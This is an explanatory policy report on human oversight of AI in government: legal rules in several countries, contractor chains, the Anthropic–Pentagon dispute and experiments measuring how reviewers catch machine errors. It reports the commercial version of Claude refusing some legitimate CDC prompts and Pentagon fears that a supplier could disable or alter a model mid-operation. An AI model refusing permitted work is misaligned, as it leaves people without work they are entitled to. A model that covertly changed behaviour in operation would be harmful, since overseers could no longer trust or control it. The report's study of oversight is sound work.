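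These duties could matter for targeting software, because the sections cover military AI as well as autonomous weapons. How much they would require depends on the qualifications. A separate Senate bill with similar wording, S. 4682, would require supervision and a means of intervention only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A contractor could argue that a system built for speed has no appropriate point at which to intervene. The committee also assigned the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

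The defense policy bill (NDAA) for fiscal year 2027 is not yet law. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version on July 22, eight days after Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's. The House bill includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*, would also require updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons. After the November elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. Negotiators had still not settled a final text in early December, judging by Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

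### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act normally treats a system as high-risk if its maker intends it for a listed purpose, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, prioritising emergency calls or examining asylum claims. A general-purpose chatbot has no such intended purpose, but an office that adapts such a chatbot to decide benefit claims changes its purpose and may then take on the maker's legal duties under Article 25.

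Article 6 contains an exception that resembles the American argument over principal bases. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a preparatory task and does not materially influence the outcome. The maker of a tool that summarises case files might claim this exception. It never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as their health, behaviour or finances. Summarising a claimant's circumstances could come close to profiling.

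Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively and, if necessary, stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not limit how many cases each of these people may handle in a day.

Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires them to describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow, how people will oversee the system and what the body will do if things go wrong. They must send the results to the national authority that supervises the market. In the United States, M-25-21 requires only a reviewer inside the agency, so an assessment may never reach an outside reader.

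These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems that public authorities already use may have longer, since the Act as adopted in 2024 gave them until August 2030. Until the duties apply, the main protection is data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's Court of Justice read that restriction broadly in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, if an official almost always follows a chatbot's recommendations, the resulting decisions might count as automated even though the official signs them. However, the case concerned a score,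 not a drafted text.

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company supplies them. A European army's targeting software is instead subject to national rules and the law of armed conflict. If a police force started using the same software, the Act would apply to that use.

### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, applies to systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it, so it is harder for a department to argue that a drafting tool is exempt because a person makes the decision. Before launching a system, the department must complete a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The resulting score places the system on one of four levels, based on how serious and how reversible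 its effects are. Systems at the two lower levels may make decisions without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels. From the second level up, the department must also have experts review the system. The directive excludes national security systems.

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. Its closest equivalent is in data protection law, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote. The previous rule, inherited from the EU, prohibited most significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The new rule allows such decisions if the organisation informs the person and lets them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data such as health records, and would therefore cover many disability claims.

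These safeguards apply only to decisions with no "meaningful human involvement". In the case of the chatbot's letter, the claimant loses the right under this law to ask for a human to step in if the benefits office can show that its official was meaningfully involved. This gives the office an incentive to describe a quick signature as meaningful. The claimant can still appeal to a tribunal.

British public bodies also have a duty under equality law to consider how their decisions affect different groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without trying to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. Officers checked every match before acting on it, but the court did not accept this as a substitute for investigating the software, partly because people also make mistakes when recognising faces.

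### Can people do the oversight that the rules require?

Nearly all these rules rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that they have two flaws.

People mostly cannot provide the oversight that the policies require. In the studies Green reviews, they defer to bad advice, override good advice and are poor at telling the two apart, and explanations of the machine's output do not reliably help. If the oversight does not work, requiring it gives agencies and the public false confidence, which makes it easier to adopt tools that are too unreliable to use. When a tool fails, the requirement also lets the agency blame the caseworker who signed, although managers chose the tool and set the number of cases the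 caseworker had to sign.

Green's evidence comes largely from tools that give a score or a prediction, so it may not apply to language models. Pesch points out that an official can check a draft sentence by sentence, which makes useful oversight possible, but officials with seven minutes per file may not provide it.

Green would keep human review but shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could examine the agency's case and reject it. None of the rules above goes that far. M-25-21 comes closest to requiring such justification and evidence, through its testing and impact assessment, but the evidence it requires is mostly about the AI rather than the human oversight. Canada's published assessments come closer to giving the public that power.

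For the benefits office, such proof could be a trial with planted errors, run at the pace staff will have to keep. A good result would no longer hold if the caseload later doubled. M-25-21 could help here because it requires agencies to reassess a system after a "significant modification", which includes changes to the conditions of use that make earlier evaluations misleading. Halving the time for each review arguably qualifies, even if the software has not changed.

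The main objection to Green's proposal is that a trial takes staff away from claims that people are waiting for. An agency may also reasonably ask why it should have to prove that its reviewers are reliable when it never tested how often unaided officials made mistakes. A fair trial would have to include unaided officials as a comparison, which adds to the work. An agency ordered to review all its grants within 30 days cannot design a trial, run it and consult the public in time. Under Green's rule, it would have to use a tool and a review process that it had already tested, or do the work by hand.

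## Contractors, contract terms and responsibility

The duties in M-25-21 fall on government agencies, but most agencies buy their language models. A developer such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic trains the model. Often a second contractor, called an integrator, builds the model into a larger system and sells it to the agency. The developer may have a contract only with the integrator, so an official can depend on terms that her agency never negotiated.

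### From the developer to the agency

The best-documented chain of contractors brought Anthropic's model, Claude, to the Pentagon. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other contractors' platforms. Anthropic sued the government in March 2026, and the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the arrangement in detail.

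| | Developer (Anthropic) | Integrator and cloud provider | Agency (Pentagon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Writes the usage policy | Agrees to the policy | Chooses uses within the policy |
| Testing | Tests the model before supplying it | Cloud provider tests security and performance | Tests each new model and approves it |
| Prompts and outputs | Cannot see the prompts | Depends on the contract and on who runs the platform | Can see them |
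| Errors | Answers to its customer under the contract | Answers to the agency under the contract | Answers to the people affected, the courts and Congress |

Anthropic's usage policy is only a contractual limit. The company cannot enforce it by technical means on the Pentagon's systems or directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and they do not affect the model's behaviour. If a military unit broke the policy, Anthropic would probably not find out unless somebody told the company.

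Anthropic also cannot alter or switch off a model that the Pentagon has installed. To update Claude, it has to supply a whole new model, which the cloud provider and the Pentagon test before use. Testers give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. Much of this account comes from an Anthropic executive, but the government offered no evidence against it and relied on his description of the testing in its own arguments.

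A civilian agency may have a different arrangement. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. An agency that first encountered such refusals during an outbreak would lose time it needed. Some projects have no integrator. For example, a DOGE staff member wrote the software that used an LLM to review the Department of Veterans Affairs' contracts.

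Responsibility for errors is harder to divide than the table suggests. Suppose an LLM's summary leaves out a medical report, and an official who relies on the summary refuses a benefit claim. The claimant appeals against the agency, no matter who built the software. The agency can try to recover its costs from the integrator, but every LLM makes some errors, so it would need a contract that sets a limit on them. The integrator may blame the model, and the developer may reply that the integrator's software never gave the model the report. They can't resolve this dispute without a log of the input the model received.

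Military suppliers have an extra defence against lawsuits over design defects. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), they are protected if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. It is unclear how courts would apply this test to a language model, because nobody can specify its answers in advance. But the warning condition gives developers a good reason to tell the Pentagon in writing which uses they consider unreliable.

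### What the purchasing rules cover

On the day it issued M-25-21, the White House budget office also issued a memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, which its director, Russell Vought (2025), titled *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. It deals with several weak points in the chain:

- **Data rights.** The supplier may not use an agency's non-public data, or the model's outputs, to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent.
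- **Access for testing.** Contracts should let the agency keep monitoring and evaluating the system while staff are using it.
- **Notice of changes.** The supplier should tell the agency before adding new AI enhancements, features or components.
- **Changing supplier.** Contracts should protect the agency from lock-in, which means depending on one supplier because moving the data or the work elsewhere would be too difficult.

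The third item is very important for review because an agency may have measured how often its staff catch one model's errors, and a replacement model may make different errors that they are worse at spotting. A new version probably counts as an enhancement, but a supplier could argue that a small adjustment does not.

Like M-25-21, M-25-22 does not cover national security systems. It was still in force in March 2026, when the General Services Administration (GSA) relied on it for a definition in its draft clause *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). GSA negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from.

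GSA wanted to add this clause to its standing contracts for AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), the draft covered data use, intellectual property, performance standards and change management, and would have overridden the seller's own commercial terms. Contractors objected to how much it covered. GSA extended the comment period to April 3 and postponed the clause, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

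GSA published a revised version on June 17 that applies to LLMs processing government data. Its requirements would pass down to developers, operators and integrators, including companies with no direct government contract, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). This would fix a weakness, since an agency's contract with an integrator does not by itself bind the developer.

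Suppliers also gained from the revision. The March draft would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". In June, GSA moved away from that wording and let suppliers keep trade secrets out of the documentation they must provide, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Outside auditors often need documentation, so the exception could make some errors harder to investigate.

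The clause was still not binding in December 2026, as far as public sources show. Letson and colleagues call the June text a proposed rule. BDO's *Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001* describes it as an advance notice, a request for comments that comes before formal rule-making. If BDO is right, GSA still has to publish a formal proposal and take comments on it before issuing a final rule.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

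Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, has always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. It allows many other uses, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The two limits caused no trouble for a long time. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

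The dispute began that autumn, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a term allowing the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "any lawful use" a required term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

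Anthropic gave different reasons for each limit. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

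The Pentagon's main reason was that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful military operation. It also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. If his account is accurate, this is a strong objection, because an officer with minutes to act cannot wait for a company to answer. Michael also feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war.

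On February 24, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were "understandable", but he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk or get Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The two threats contradict each other because they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

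### The ban and the two court rulings

Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies that already relied on it, such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon later gave its own offices 180 days, until September 1, to remove Claude.

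The formal designation that followed was narrower than Hegseth's announcement, which on its own would have led an integrator to think it had to cut all ties with Anthropic. Government lawyers told the California court that the designation would not stop defence contractors from using Claude in other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They said contractors could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system.

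Meanwhile, the military had embedded Claude deeply in its systems and was still using it to support the bombing in the Iran campaign, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. This shows how hard it is to replace a model quickly once urgent work depends on it. It does not prove that the Pentagon's fears were insincere, since removing a tool in the middle of a war carries its own risks.

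The Pentagon had acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged its actions in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the ban on March 26 and ruled largely for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. In her view, a company that openly insists on contract terms does not fit that definition.

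Lin also found the Pentagon's technical case weak. In mid-March, Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates, and the government later said that real-time access was not its "true concern". The remaining concern was that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin noted that many suppliers of defence software could do the same, and found no explanation in the record of why the Pentagon's own tests would miss it.

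The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. It refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's decision and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority required only that the Pentagon's judgement be reasonable and held that this law does not require a hostile motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge thought that this law, like the first, required malice.

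The two courts drew on some of the same events. The majority in Washington cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at the CDC and an occasion when Anthropic had reportedly objected to a possible military operation. Lin had found that the refusals came from the commercial model, not Claude Gov. She had also found that the reported objection was a question one executive had asked a contractor, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object. Her account of the facts is more convincing because it separates the two versions of Claude. But the majority's worry is reasonable, because developers do train models to refuse some requests, and testers may not think to try the request that matters in a battle.

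### Where the dispute stands

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*) expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

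The court had not announced a decision as of late November, and none appears to have been made public since. At the start of December 2026, the Pentagon can therefore still keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The appeals court's ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. The removal seems to have taken longer than planned, since ETV Bharat reported that it was still under way in late September, after both deadlines had passed.

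The Pentagon had other suppliers ready. OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the break, and GenAI.mil already offered other companies' chatbots. It is less clear which model took over Claude's classified work, since GenAI.mil's ChatGPT is only for unclassified work. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on their own "safety layer". Amodei called it "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, but he was not a neutral judge because OpenAI is a competitor.

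### Are a supplier's limits a check on government?

Supporters of Anthropic argue that developers know best where their models fail and can set limits faster than Congress can pass laws. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials warn that companies will stop adopting safeguards if the Pentagon can exclude them over any safeguard it dislikes. Opponents argue that elected authorities should decide how a country defends itself, because voters cannot remove Anthropic's chief executive and the company can change its policy at any time.

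This objection applies much more strongly to a company that controls an operation than to one that refuses to sell. A company that must approve exceptions during a mission shares in military command, while one that says in advance what it will not supply leaves the government free to buy elsewhere. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could always have done so. Refusing to sell would give a company real power only if no competitor had an adequate model. That is possible, since the former officials point to the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with advanced cyber capabilities.

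The two limits were a weak check in practice. Anthropic could not see or prevent violations, and the Pentagon replaced the company when it insisted on the limits. The limit on autonomous warfare also has the same gap as Directive 3000.09, because it would probably not apply if an officer glanced at Claude's recommendation and approved it.

The argument that elected officials should decide does not fully support the Pentagon's position either. A contract that allows "any lawful use" lets the executive branch decide what is lawful, often in secret, and Congress is elected too. If Congress wrote the two limits into law, they would bind the government whichever model it used, and no company could waive them. The draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would do part of this for weapons. Until such a law passes, a supplier's refusal is useful mainly as a public warning from people who know the model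 well.

### Contractors that prepare the decision

In WISeR, the Medicare trial that began in January 2026, the contractor supplies the software and also receives each request for treatment, assesses it against Medicare's rules and issues the answer. According to its *WISeR Model RFA*, CMS looked for companies that already manage such approvals for other insurers. The contractors must answer within two or three days. CMS has not confirmed that any of them uses an LLM.

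CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets out how CMS calculates the companies' share of the savings from a refused request:

Payment = regional benchmark, less the WISeR discount × payment rate × quality adjustment

The regional benchmark is the average amount Medicare spends on that service in that area. If a doctor sends in a claim without making the request first, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it, and the calculation starts from the amount Medicare would have paid. The quality adjustment lowers the payment if the company's decisions are inaccurate or late.

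In an invented example, $1,000 remains after the discount, the payment rate is 10% and there is no quality reduction. The company earns $100 for a refusal and nothing for an approval. Morgan Lewis' *CMS Is Getting WISeR About Medicare Waste* (2025) compares this payment method with an earlier Medicare programme, in which recovery auditors earned a share of the improper payments they found.

Besides requiring a clinician to review every refusal, CMS has built in several safeguards against wrongful ones:

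- The company gets only one payment per patient for a given service, however often the doctor resubmits the request, and it bears the cost of each review.
- The company loses the payment if a resubmission or an appeal overturns the refusal.
- CMS audits the decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the trial.

These rules make a wrongful refusal unprofitable if somebody challenges it. If the company in the example wrongly refuses 100 requests and doctors or patients get 20 of the refusals overturned, it loses $2,000 and keeps $8,000, unless CMS's audits catch the rest. Whether wrongful refusals are profitable overall therefore depends largely on how many decisions CMS audits and how large the quality reductions are.

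Deadlines may create the opposite incentive. An approval can be automatic, while a refusal takes a clinician's time, so a company that is short of clinicians could meet its time limits most easily by approving doubtful requests. It would earn nothing from those approvals but would avoid a penalty for lateness. It is hard to predict which incentive will be stronger.

There appear to be no published first-year results on refusals, successful appeals or audit findings. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, projected a modest first-year effect. The trial covers a small share of Medicare spending. Most of that share is for skin substitutes, whose cost has grown mainly because of rising prices, which reviewing requests does not directly lower.

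Total savings would be a poor measure of the safeguards, because a wrongful refusal saves Medicare as much as a correct one. It would be more useful for CMS to publish how often the clinicians reject refusals the software proposes. A rate close to zero, like a signature, would not show whether the clinicians were really checking. CMS could check this by giving a sample of the same files to clinicians who have not seen the software's answers and have no stake in the savings.

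## Experiments and trials with human reviewers

Researchers can test whether reviewers check a machine's advice by deliberately including some wrong advice. Psychologists and political scientists have run such experiments for years, but mostly with advice labelled as an algorithm's rather than text from a language model. The few studies of government staff using LLMs have instead measured time, quality and satisfaction. As a result, there is fairly good evidence on how people respond to wrong advice in simple tasks, but almost none on how often officials catch mistakes in an LLM's draft.

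### Identifying aircraft in seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on national security judgements, with about 9,000 participants, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to say whether each one belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. In most rounds they received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the algorithm or analyst as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

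Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Other things being equal, people with the least background in AI switched to the algorithm's answer 20% of the time, people with a moderate background 25%, and people with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn think people with a moderate background know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to know its limits. Participants also switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had a shorter time limit but also differed in how much of the aircraft was visible, so the result doesn't show the effect of time alone.

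Switching answers doesn't always show automation bias, because someone who replaces a wrong answer with a right one has used the advice well. The task was also too hard for many participants, and people who can't tell the aircraft apart have little reason to prefer their own answers to anyone else's. In five practice rounds without a time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing.

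A later study comes closer to measuring a catch rate. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They limited the analysis to the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. When the algorithm was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of rounds, and the comparison group in 18.2%.

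The cadets did not catch all of the other 91.7% of errors, because some of them had already given the wrong answer, which the algorithm then confirmed. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If their first answers in the easier rounds were about as accurate as in practice, the final answer would have been wrong in roughly 31% of the cadets' rounds (23% wrong from the start plus 8% switched to the wrong answer) and 66% of the public's. The cadets would then have caught about 69% of errors and the public about 34%. Both catch rates are probably too high, since the practice rounds had no time limit.

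Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make distrust of algorithms a much bigger problem than excessive trust. But this figure seems to include people who already agreed with the advice and so had nothing to change. The 702 members of the public each played five easier rounds with a four in nine chance of getting AI advice, which should produce about 1,560 rounds with advice. The paper reports 1,592, so its count almost certainly includes rounds in which the person already agreed with the algorithm. Distrust can still do harm, as in the paper's example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification.

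Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' better results may be due to their training, but concede that they can't prove this. The cadets took the test in 2025 and were all at an American academy, while the public took it in 2022 and came from nine countries. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the researchers described the adviser as well tested (8.5% of rounds against 4.6%). That would be sensible in real life, but the description was uninformative in this experiment because the "well tested" adviser was wrong just as often. An agency's reviewers are in a similar position if all they know about a model's accuracy is what the contractor told them.

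The experiment tested only whether people accept bad advice and could not test whether they miss what the machine leaves out, as a case worker might when trusting an incomplete summary. An officer choosing targets in the air campaign against Iran would also have had far more at stake than a student earning a little course credit, but it is hard to say whether that would make the officer more careful or more hurried.

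Experiments with civil servants are rarer. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran a series of experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, and found no evidence that people followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. This eases the concern that people defer especially to algorithms, but civil servants may be equally bad at catching errors from either source.

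### Wrong advice under time pressure

The clearest evidence on deadlines comes from *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023). In the experiment, participants played doctors choosing a medicine for each sick alien by applying a set of rules to its symptoms. The puzzle needs no medical knowledge, but it takes some effort, and participants who make that effort can tell when the AI is wrong.

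The researchers compared four arrangements:

- no AI help;
- a recommendation with an explanation, shown before the participant decided;
- the same recommendation and explanation, shown only after a first answer;
- a random mix of the three.

In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with timers on the screen and some without. Among those with timers, people who saw the AI's recommendation first accepted more of its wrong answers than the other groups did, and they worked faster. There was no such difference among people without timers. So a way of showing advice that is fairly safe in an unhurried test can be less safe in an office with a backlog.

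In an earlier experiment, 159 people worked with a timer that turned on and off every five minutes. Their behavior changed when they first came under time pressure, but it did not change back when the timer was turned off. If officials behave in the same way, they may not return to their earlier habits after a rush. But a 20-minute session is weak evidence for this, and nobody seems to have tested it over weeks.

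Swaroop and colleagues could also predict from the first half of a session who would rely too much on the AI in the second half. Personality tests were only marginally useful for this, so an agency would learn more from testing its reviewers on the actual task. The average rate at which reviewers catch errors might hide a few people who accept nearly everything.

These results fit earlier research. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites studies in which time pressure and complex tasks seemed to increase over-reliance, and one in which people relied less on the machine when they had to answer to others for their decisions. Some field studies are more encouraging than Green's conclusion that people mostly cannot provide the oversight that policies demand. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues,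 2026) cites several in which child welfare workers knew the weaknesses of their scoring tools and overrode bad recommendations, or changed the inputs to get a different score. But those workers often knew the family, while an official who knows a claimant only through an LLM's summary has nothing to check the summary against.

### The Colorado unemployment-claims trial

The best trial of an LLM in government casework took place in Colorado, where state officials called adjudicators decide who gets unemployment benefits. If a worker and an employer disagree about why the job ended, the adjudicator sends them written questions. Many adjudicators keep their own spreadsheet of questions to copy and adapt. Magesh, Martin and colleagues worked with the state and the US Department of Labor to build a tool to help with this work, which they describe in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*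 (2026).

The tool used two small language models, both versions of Meta's Llama 3 that the researchers had trained further on Colorado's records. One model suggested topics to ask about, such as an accusation of sleeping on a night shift. The adjudicator chose among these topics or typed her own instructions, and the other model drafted the questions. She could then edit, delete or add questions. The tool did not recommend whether to pay the claim.

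Eight adjudicators took part. The researchers selected 200 past claims in which the worker had quit, leaving out any that the eight had handled before. They assigned each claim to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. Each adjudicator did ten claims a week and alternated between using the tool and working alone. They completed 788 of the planned 800 drafts because one adjudicator was promoted partway through.

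To judge quality, six of the state's quality reviewers and managers compared pairs of drafts for the same claim and chose the one they would rather send, without knowing who or what had written each. Their 1,598 comparisons also included drafts by the model alone and the questions the state had sent when the claim was new.

The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft. The p-value was 0.8, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 80% of the time if the tool had no effect. Adjudicators finished a few more of the easy claims very quickly, but on harder claims they spent the time they had saved on editing. The tool also lengthened the questionnaires that claimants and employers had to answer, from 3.8 questions to 4.3.

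| Drafts compared | Pairs | What the quality reviewers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with the tool, or adjudicator alone | 750 | No clear preference (p = 0.37) |
| Adjudicator with the tool, or model alone | 202 | Adjudicator with the tool (p < 0.001) |
| Model alone, or the questions originally sent | 90 | Model 54%, original 31%, equal 14% (p = 0.1) |
| Adjudicator alone in the trial, or the questions originally sent | 105 | Trial draft 56%, original 26% (p = 0.001) |

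All eight adjudicators nevertheless called the tool very or somewhat useful, and six said they would use it regularly, but only half thought it saved them time. Their satisfaction was a poor guide to the results here. Magesh and colleagues cite a worse case, a trial in which an AI assistant led software engineers to write less secure code and made them more confident that it was secure.

### Why the old files made the tool look better

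Reviewers preferred the model's drafts to the agency's old files by 54% to 31%, but they also preferred the work of adjudicators who used no AI in the trial to the old files, by 56% to 26% (last row of the table). Most or all of the model's apparent improvement therefore came from something other than the model. An agency without a control group would probably have made only the first comparison, and might well have bought the tool.

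Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations. The eight adjudicators may have been better than average, since the state did not choose them at random. They also worked in favourable conditions, with all the information on one screen and no backlog. Finally, they may have taken more care because they knew researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect). The old questionnaires came from ordinary staff working without these advantages. The comparison between the model and the old files also rests on only 90 pairs, and its p-value of 0.1 is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

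The trial had no backlog, so its results are difficult to apply to urgent work. During the pandemic, the share of US unemployment benefits paid on time fell from 90% to 52%. Magesh and colleagues expect the tool to be most useful at times like that, because it writes about as well as an experienced adjudicator working in good conditions and could help new staff. This is plausible, but adjudicators in the trial improved the model's drafts by editing them, and people in a hurry would cut that step. With a backlog, the tool might save much more than four seconds but lead to worse final questions.

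One result in the trial supports the idea that the tool could help weaker staff. Two adjudicators said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and the quality reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with its help. Their unaided drafts were worse than their colleagues' drafts, but the gap disappeared with the tool. Magesh and colleagues describe this as a benefit for less experienced adjudicators, but they grouped people by their survey answers, not by experience. A result from two people is weak evidence, though it is a good reason to run another trial with new recruits.

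The adjudicators sent the model's draft unchanged 22% of the time and discarded it completely only 1% of the time. Magesh and colleagues take the frequent editing as a sign that the adjudicators did not rely on the model too much. The edits show that the adjudicators were reading the drafts, but not that they noticed the model's mistakes, because nobody planted mistakes in the drafts or counted the ones the model made. The trial also covered only the questions, so it doesn't show whether the tool changed who got benefits, how long they waited or how many appealed.

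Evidence from medicine is similarly mixed. According to the same paper, one study found that AI-written clinical notes were longer and often better, but were prone to factual errors and did not clearly save doctors time.

### The British asylum pilots

The UK Home Office tested its two asylum tools on live claims in 2024. One summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, and the other searches the government's information about conditions in claimants' countries. *Automating the hostile environment*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group, names the contractor as Methods Analytics and the model as ChatGPT-4.

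The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports the results of both pilots. In each, officials timed their own work, and the Home Office compared those who had the tool with those who did not.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
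| Cases logged (with / without) | 334 / 95 | 270 / 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |

These savings are much larger than those in Colorado, probably partly because the tasks differed. An official can read a summary much faster than a long transcript, whereas a Colorado adjudicator still had to get the questions right. But the British figures are less reliable. The Home Office chose offices that were available and did not assign officials at random, and people who record their own times may misremember them. The 23-minute figure also excludes the time technical specialists spent checking every summary before the officials saw it.

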